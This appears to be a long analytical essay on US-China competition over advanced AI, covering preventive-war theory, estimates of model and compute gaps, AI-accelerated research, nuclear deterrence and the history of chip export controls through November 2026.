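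Standard models imply that a rising state should avoid war because it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that this leaves some cases unexplained, such as Germany and Japan, which were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Monteiro and Debs ask why such a state would expect its situation to get worse. For China, one possible reason is that the United States might stop its rise. The Chinese government should be patient if it expects to catch up, but it has less reason to be if it expects American controls to keep it permanently behind.

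When the leader is far ahead, it may be more dangerous than its rival. Schub (2017), in *Unfair Fights*, extends the bargaining model and finds that a large initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely, partly because a strong state loses less by fighting a weak one. This conflicts with Organski's view that a large gap keeps the peace. In AI, it would mean worrying less about China approaching parity and more about an American government that has a large lead and sees a chance to keep it with small losses.

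Both governments may think they are the declining power. Each would then wait for the other to offer concessions in advance in return for its patience, and neither would. A bargain of this kind requires some agreement about who is rising, which is one reason measuring AI capabilities matters for diplomacy.

Timing matters too. Leopold Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once an American win was clear, but in the model the American promise would be worth least at that point. An offer would do more good earlier, while China could still hurt the United States. It would have to consist of things China could keep, such as territory, weapons or technology it already held.

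Short time horizons may make American leaders less inclined to attack a rising rival than the theory suggests. Tingley quotes Ripsman and Levy's observation that democratic leaders tend to think in the short term, which weakens their incentive to use force against distant threats. A president who will leave office in a few years has little reason to start a war over the balance of power in 2040, whereas Xi has no term limit. But if AI shifted the balance within a single presidency, a short horizon would no longer restrain the president.

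### When AI might prompt an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) try to judge how likely a preventive attack over AI is. They ask what would tempt a government to use force to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival.

In their framework, leaders would consider four variables. Three correspond closely to terms in the formula: how large and fast the shift in power would be, how well an attack would work, and what it would cost. The fourth is how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. The formula has no term for this because it assumes that the stronger side will press its advantage as far as it can. A government that expected its rival to be satisfied with less would have less reason to attack.

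After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A country that already had AGI would know what it was worth, and it might have a better chance of winning and suffer fewer losses against a weaker rival. A country trying to prevent a monopoly has more to fear, but it would have to start a war based on a forecast. Their result also fits Schub's finding about large gaps in power.

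The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* rates the danger higher. It applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and argues that they, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state has built it. Choosing between RAND's "low" and the post's "significant" is hard because neither source can cite a case of one state attacking another over AI, and because even a low annual probability of nuclear war would be significant. The RAND estimate seems better supported as a description of how governments think now, and the post is a fair warning about what would happen if they came to expect superintelligence soon.

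The risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The final version of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds the risk highest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. The newsletter Import AI pointed out that people who explain to politicians how powerful AI may become could therefore be making an attack more likely, though keeping politicians ignorant is hardly a sensible alternative.

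Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Kreps, also stresses what governments believe. A government that fears its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike may act on that fear, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that such a government could feel an "imperative to strike first".

Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack by how they affect the would-be attacker. A country can protect and hide its AI facilities, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. It can threaten to retaliate, which increases the harm an attacker can expect, although threats deter less when sabotage can't be traced. Or it can reward its rival for holding back, for example by being open about its work or sharing the technology, which makes peace more attractive. The two-round model suggests that rewards should come early and that protection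 should not look like preparation for a breakout.

Governments would also have to know when to act. CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. It adds that these phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive as a distinct event that outsiders can observe. In that case the declining power would have no obvious last chance to attack, and it would probably learn how much it had lost only from the terms its rival began to demand.

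## How large and how fast a shift AI could bring

A preventive attack over AI would make sense only to a government that expected to lose a great deal of power soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence might decide the contest permanently. Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to take years to change factories and armies. Much of the disagreement over how Washington should respond depends on which of them is closer to right. Today's gaps between the two countries look contradictory, because American models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones while American computing power is several times greater.

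### A few months between models

The strongest Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag as the time since a closed model, one whose parameters its developer keeps private, first matched its score on a combined index of tests. When Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on 4 November, it matched an American model that was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. Since 2024 the best-known open-weight models have been roughly two to six months behind at launch.

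China does better on some measures. On a different index, Kimi ranked second in the world when it first went on sale in October, with a score of 55. It was behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Most other measures put open-weight models further behind. The research group Epoch AI found that the best of them had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October, when the Chinese model GLM-5.3 led the open-weight field. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier GLM model and one from DeepSeek. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six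 to ten months through most of 2025.

A company can also choose to limit what its released model can do. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that skill before releasing the model (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A test of the public model would therefore understate what Moonshot can build.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. These comparisons also leave out anything the labs have not released. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that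 American labs lead Chinese labs by six to nine months. Most serious estimates fall between three and nine months, though the low end understates China's lag.

A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

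### A much larger gap in compute

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing capacity from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the chips inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips those were. They put the capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

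Horinger therefore has about 7% of the capacity of the world's leader. Estimates of its capacity range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so its share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger. Even so, the gap is large, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

For the two countries as a whole, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Wang puts it at seven to one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a figure of five to one and had to explain why such an advantage would produce a lead of only three to six months.

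Its answer is that nobody trains a model on a whole country's chips. By its estimate, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%, and each firm divided its share among many uses. The compute available to a single project is what matters at the frontier. Parrack thinks a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, well short of nine times. If China pooled its chips and the United States did not, China could catch up or even take the lead.

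Research speed also grows more slowly than compute. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the increase in compute. By the same rule, nine times the compute would triple the speed.

If American labs do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, Chinese labs make a little over six months' progress in the time American labs make twelve, and the American lead should grow by more than five months a year. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew only from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, so something has been helping Chinese labs keep up.

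Chinese labs probably stay close behind American ones by copying, because it is easier to follow than to lead. According to TIME, distillation may explain part of the Chinese models' strength. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds smuggled and rented American chips, which Anthropic had also blamed. In November Washington and the American labs moved to block all three, which Parekh suggests could widen the American lead to nine months, from three to six. If the lead is still three to six months in 2027, Chinese labs needed American help less than Washington believed.

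A country needs chips to use its AI models as well as to train them, and model comparisons don't measure that capacity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and that total compute would matter more for economic and technological power. In Parrack's example, China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China spends half a unit on research and an American lab matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for using AI, 17 times China's remaining half. In an economy or a war, the number of AI workers might matter more than a slight difference in their ability.

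For this reason Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power, and say that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. But data centres full of American chips also run Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can use, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

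### The case for a sudden shift

How much a three-month lead matters depends on how much progress a lab can make in three months. Suppose AI began doing AI research and made the leading lab ten times as fast. In three months, that lab would make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years, which is within the one- to three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive. A rival three months behind might reach the same point three months later, but only if it had the chips it needed and the leader had not stopped it in the meantime.

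AI could speed up its own development by improving the software, designing better chips, and helping to manufacture more of them. Software improvements could come fastest because they need no new factories. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

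OpenAI published the best evidence that this has started. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

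A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Then on 29 November *The News International* published an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

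The two companies' figures can both be right, because OpenAI counted tasks and Google DeepMind measured overall progress. A lab that automates half its work still has to wait for the other half. If AI did a share f of all research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast:

| Share of research that AI does | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times |
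| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

OpenAI's percentages cover only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, so its real speed-up in October was probably well below 1.9. The lower rows are more worrying, because going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed, while going from 23% to 46% adds little. A lab could therefore spend years automating its work with modest effects on progress, then speed up sharply as it automated the last few jobs. Accidents and the shortage of chips for experiments would slow this down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, which is about as long as the American lead on some measures.

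As of December 2026, no sudden transition seems to be under way. Google DeepMind's index has risen steadily, and Chinese models have not fallen further behind American ones, as they would if American labs had begun to pull rapidly ahead. But both facts describe the past, and the comparison covers only released models. Anyone who concludes from them that a jump will never come has to explain why AI will remain unable to do the last jobs in AI research.

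### Could the leader disarm its rival?

Even a sudden jump in AI would not give a country a decisive strategic advantage if the losing side could still destroy its rival's cities. James Fearon's paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is based on this point. He argues that before nuclear weapons, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side would normally win. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. Nobody invades North Korea, for example, although it has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy.

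To end nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let a country either destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon doubts the second as much as the first, because a bomb does not have to travel by missile. A government facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle small devices into the other country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already worked on a nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

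In a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the first possibility weapon by weapon. Submarines are the hardest to find because the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint signals, but a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine from a loudspeaker. The attacker would have to find every submarine at once, since a single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

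Launchers that move by road are more exposed. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images than their analysts can look at, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an AI system to recognise them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think such a system could shrink the search area enormously. But nets over roads, decoys and faster lorries are cheap countermeasures that need no advanced AI.

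An attacker would also need near-certainty of destroying every target. With 100 targets and an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. At 99.9% for each target it rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation, and nobody could rehearse the attack to check these figures. Lalwani doubts that a president would act on an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon. Winter-Levy adds that technological dominance did not bring the United States political control in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

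Both see more danger in a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, because even a command bunker 700 metres underground has to send out its orders. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and using codes on paper.

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced. They write that people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how human beings could defeat them. Fearon objects that this kind of argument has no limit. If superintelligence may do anything that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no way to guard against them, and a government's only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere. His argument is the stronger one for policy, since a government has to plan for specific threats, but he cannot put a probability on the unknown ones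 either.

Fearon's argument is compatible with large shifts short of conquest. He says the first country to use AI well in battle might seize territory that its opponent did not regard as vital, and gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the region. The Taiwan dispute matters more for peace than the remote possibility of disarming a nuclear power, because even a modest advantage could tempt one side to use force there.

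Winter-Levy argues that a window of vulnerability opens when AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened country adapts, even if neither happens very fast. Some windows would be easy to see, because a country can't fill an ocean with sensors in secret. But a leap in the software that analyzes existing satellite pictures would be invisible, and the threatened country might not know that it needed to move its launchers.

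### Slow adoption and stolen secrets

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to the idea of a race to be first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that new technologies change the balance of power mainly by spreading through a whole economy, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because American industry adopted machine tools widely and had enough trained engineers to use them. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding attributes America's continued lead to its wider use of computers.

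On this view, governments can learn little from a lead of three months, or even two years, in the best model, and should ask instead which country has the engineers, managers and firms to put ordinary AI to work. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at inventing new technologies than at spreading them. The security company Recorded Future (2025) also expects diffusion rather than innovation to decide the contest, though it does not make his longer historical argument.

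Unlike a machine tool, an AI agent might train its own operators and do much of the work of installing itself. Fearon gives a reason to think that adoption would still be slow. An idea for a drone swarm has to pass through factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things, and then soldiers have to practise with it. If AI speeds up everything except those decisions, they will limit how fast adoption can go. The delays also protect the country that is behind by giving it time to copy.

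Spying could also shorten a lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their parameters or learn the secrets behind them, and says the labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. A theft could erase a two-year lead within days. But a Chinese lab with a stolen model would still have only a ninth of America's compute to run it on, so it could operate far fewer copies. Espionage would remove the lead in models, which Aschenbrenner worries about most, but not the lead in compute, which RAND and Parrack value.

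The American lead is therefore easier to lose and harder to turn into dominance than the word "race" suggests. The evidence favours a shift that builds over years and matters most in hacking, the economy and a fight over Taiwan. A jump within months is possible, and the table of research speeds shows how it might come with little warning. A jump that would let one country safely disarm the other is much less likely.

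### What would change minds

Each of the three camps needs the shift to have a particular shape, and so does the plan to ride out the race.

| Position | What it needs to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead | The lead can grow, and a bigger lead brings real power | The Chinese lag stays at three or four months through 2027 in spite of the new restrictions |
| Make room for China | AI spreads quickly, or changes the balance slowly enough for both sides to adapt | The lag grows quickly and American output or weapons improve with it |
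| Threaten sabotage (MAIM) | A sudden jump lies ahead, and outsiders can see it coming | Research speeds up gradually with no clear threshold, or jumps unseen inside one lab |
| Ride out the race | A country can survive being second for a while | One country learns to find or disable nuclear forces faster than the other can adapt |

The threat of sabotage has the hardest conditions to meet. If the shift is slow, there is little worth sabotaging, and if it is fast and hidden, sabotage comes too late. A fast shift is also a problem, though a milder one, for supporters of an American lead, because it gives Beijing more reason to attack.

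The most useful single measurement would be the pace of progress with compute held constant. Google DeepMind's index rose steadily while its compute grew, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from chips and how much from AI helping with the research. If capability began to climb faster with the same compute and staff, Google DeepMind's October finding would no longer be reassuring. If agents took over most research tasks and capability still did not climb faster, Aschenbrenner's forecast would look much weaker. The labs already have the data, but they and Chinese labs would have to publish it on a common scale before either government could use it to judge the other.

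The US Navy could use AI to search for its own nuclear-armed submarines, and the Chinese army could do the same with its nuclear missile launchers. A failed search would reassure the owner. Neither service would publish the result, so each government would learn how safe its own weapons were but would still have to guess about its rival's.

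## Bargaining over AI chips

Washington can share or withhold computing power more easily than any other part of its lead in AI, and it has been bargaining with Beijing over chips since 2022. But chips are awkward to trade, because selling China advanced AI chips earns Nvidia money now and gives China more computing power the next time the two governments disagree. Soybean sales, by contrast, benefit both countries and barely change the balance of power.

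### Concessions that change the next round

In the two-round model, power shifted regardless of what the two countries agreed. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied what happens when the agreement itself causes the shift. In each round, one of two states proposes how to divide a territory, and the other accepts or goes to war. The share each state holds after one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. A state that gives up land therefore also loses bargaining power, and nothing prevents its rival from demanding more.

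Fearon proved that such demands need not end in war, even when the state giving way can see the later ones coming. This holds as long as the states can divide the land as finely as they like and giving up a small piece barely changes each side's odds of winning a war. Each time, the state making the demands asks for only as much as its rival would give up rather than fight. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics".

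In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. Each slice conceded is then c(1 − δ)² of the land, where c is the conceding state's cost of war relative to the value of using all the land for one round, and δ is again the weight both states give to the next round. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 1% of the land. If land had no effect on power, the same state would concede 10% at once and nothing afterwards. A state that anticipates how a concession will affect its future strength therefore concedes more slowly, but in this version it continues until it has no land left.

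That outcome depends on how much strength a state gains from extra land. If strength rises faster than land, the state that starts ahead gradually absorbs the other. If strength rises more slowly, the state making concessions loses land faster than it loses strength, so it becomes less willing to concede, and the demands stop near an equal division.

War becomes possible when a small concession makes a big difference to strength. Suppose A holds 70% of the land and would win a war 60% of the time. War costs each side half a round's use of all the land. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, owning all the land forever is worth ten rounds' use of it. B can expect 3.5 rounds' worth from fighting and only 3 from keeping its 30% forever, so it will fight unless it gets more. It demands a piece containing 1% of the land.

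| What A does | A's chance of winning next round | What A can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fights now | The war has settled the matter | 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Gives up 1% of ordinary land | 59% | 0.69 + 0.9 × (5.9 − 0.5) = 5.55 |
| Gives up a hilltop that makes up 1% | 55% | 0.69 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 0.5) = 5.19 |

A gives up the ordinary land but goes to war over the hilltop. B would gain by promising not to exploit the hilltop, but A has no reason to believe the promise. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights. He also shows that if A cares enough about the future, any concession of a fixed size, however small, can lead to war.

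Chips usually resemble ordinary land, which can be ceded a little at a time. A licence can cover a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and if Parrack is right that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, each extra batch adds less than the one before. Chips also go out of date, so a concession fades unless Washington renews it. On these assumptions, modest sales are unlikely to provoke a war and might not lead to endless demands. But if some amount of compute would let China automate AI research, the shipment that took it past that amount would be like a strategic hilltop, a single concession that shifts the balance of power. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or how many chips it would take to reach it.

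### Bargaining over the shift itself

A rising power that frightens its rival could offer to rise more slowly. Fearon mentioned this possibility in 1995, and the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux worked it out in *Bargaining over power* (2011). In his model, two states divide a territory, which they value for itself, and a stock of resources such as weapons, which matter only because they help win wars. War never occurs, however large or fast the expected shift in power. The rising state gives up enough resources now that it will be too weak to break the deal later, so its rival does not have to trust it.

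States have often done something like this. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his country's rebuilt navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, Russia gave Austria a share of Poland in 1772 as compensation. France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1951 so that each could see whether the other was preparing for war. Chadefaux suspects that most bargains of this kind leave no trace, because governments don't begin a build-up that they expect others to resist.

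Chadefaux also describes cases where the method fails. It is hard to offer part of a capability that comes all at once, such as a first nuclear weapon. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also weakens itself against its other neighbours, which for China include India and Japan. The most serious problem arises when the same thing provides both wealth and power, as economic growth does. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. AI chips also provide both, since a data centre that runs a shopping site this year can train a military model next year.

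Chadefaux finds that bargaining over such assets can end in war even if states can divide them into small parts, provided that the states value the future differently. The worst case is a patient declining state facing an impatient rising one, because the impatient state won't give up anything now for the sake of later rounds. Chadefaux would expect autocracies to be more patient than democracies, which makes a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. If China is catching up, the roles are reversed, with the democracy declining and the autocracy rising. But if the United States is about to pull away, as some in Beijing may fear, China is the declining autocracy and the United States the rising democracy. Chadefaux adds that nobody can measure a government's patience directly.

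Export controls slow a rival but give it nothing in return. In four years of bargaining over chips, neither government has publicly offered to limit its own computing power.

### From the first controls to the H20

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to those chips, and Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20.

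China has used mineral exports as leverage of its own. It refines nearly all the world's gallium and much of its germanium and antimony, which go into chips, infrared sensors and ammunition. Washington tightened its chip controls again on 2 December 2024, and the next day China banned exports of all three minerals to the United States.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 divided countries into tiers, with licence requirements for most and easier terms for those Washington trusted. It also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said on 13 May that it would rescind and replace the rule, but took eighteen months to do so. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release announcing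 the decision was itself a rule.

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20 to China by telling Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The same month, in response to American tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Car factories in several countries ran short of magnets. In July the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 after all, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

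Few H20s reached China even then. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

Both governments tried broader measures that autumn. On 30 September 2025 Washington published a rule that extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Beijing replied on 9 October with rules on foreign goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump met Xi in Busan at the end of the month, both sides suspended their new rules for a year. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

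### Licences that moved few chips

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. By the Commerce Department's measure, an H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of an H20. Under the licence terms in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, Nvidia may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many H200s as it ships to customers in the United States. It must also show that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American ones, and its Chinese customers must stop unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely.

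The ceiling resembles the ratios of the 1922 naval treaty, which allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States. But Japan signed that treaty, and the ratio covered each country's entire main fleet. The chip ratio is an American licensing condition on a single product, and American companies buy newer and better chips.

By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or as many as 750,000 in all. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the full amount would have roughly nine times the processing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

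Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that in July an American trade official said "very few" AI chips had been shipped to China and Hong Kong, and that in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. So by then the obstacle was Beijing, which probably wanted to keep a home market for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese labs that needed Nvidia chips could rent them abroad. The American trade representative said that chip controls had not come up at the May summit.

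### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese labs could rent chips because the controls dealt mainly with who owned them. A company in Malaysia with no Chinese owners could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese lab. The Biden rule would have required a licence for many such purchases, but nobody enforced it. AsiaOne reports that chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It also told legitimate data centre operators that they need not stop what they were doing.

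The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also restricts exports based on who uses the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked sites count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work between them.

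Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case.

The rule requires a licence for every shipment of advanced chips to the five countries that Washington singled out as diversion risks, including Singapore and Malaysia, unless the customer is an American company. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export controls. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, and it repeals the Biden rule.

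The rule has large gaps, some of them deliberate. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which Chinese internet companies run on a huge scale. Chinese companies may also still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026).

The rule appeared three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and AsiaOne notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings. The rule may have been a bargaining move, but American politics explains its timing at least as well. Jensen Huang had resigned a few days earlier, after reports of an affair with a woman who worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company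 but the Commerce Department had not.

The Commerce Department then announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself. The government was probably too divided to be following a single plan for the summit.

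Beijing saw the rule as a broken promise. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised "necessary measures". Stan describes an unwritten bargain under the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology curbs and China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials also complained that shipments of rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

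China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. Instead it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The extension was only two months, while the previous suspension had lasted a year. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill", but it also reports that China kept its separate ban on sales to the American military. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America story, cites analysts who explain the new date by noting that it roughly matches the timing of the trade truce.

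### Sell or deny?

Both sides of the American argument about chip sales claim that the record supports them. The case for selling depends on Chinese developers getting used to American products. Lutnick made this harder by announcing it on television in July 2025, when he said that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were offended, and the campaign against the H20 followed.

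Which position is right depends largely on whether Nvidia chips sold to China replace Huawei chips or add to them. If they replace them, Huawei loses sales and China's chip industry grows more slowly, as Huang argues. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, the Nvidia chips give China extra computing power. The production figures favour the second answer, since Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's and Chinese labs want far more chips than Huawei can make.

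China's refusal to let in the H200s suggests that officials believe imports would take customers from Huawei, which supports part of Huang's argument. But it also means the strategy cannot work at present, because Washington can't make China dependent on chips that Chinese customs turns away.

The evidence on smuggling is also awkward for both camps. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. This shows that the controls leaked, but it also suggests that they were keeping out something Chinese labs badly wanted, since people don't pay smugglers for things they can easily do without.

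In forecasts, renting chips abroad mattered more to China than smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Stan cites, had expected the kind of access the new rule restricts to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute. The record since 2022 is a poor test of denial because China never had to do without American chips. Under these leaky controls, Chinese models stayed within three to nine months of American ones. Strict denial might do more, but the United States has only just begun to try it, and the exemptions are still large.

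Huawei has benefited from leaks as well. In 2024 analysts took apart one of its Ascend AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to a Chinese design company whose order matched the chip. Some of the growth in Ascend production therefore came from Taiwanese factories, though opponents of the controls cite that growth as proof that denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking. The November rule addresses this route by tightening the terms for chip designers.

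DeepSeek's history is the most instructive, because the company has worked with both kinds of chip. It used about 2,000 Nvidia H800s to train the model that made it famous around the start of 2025. The H800 was a weakened chip that Washington had let Nvidia sell to China for a year. Opponents of export controls cite how few chips DeepSeek needed, while supporters reply that the chips were Nvidia's, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

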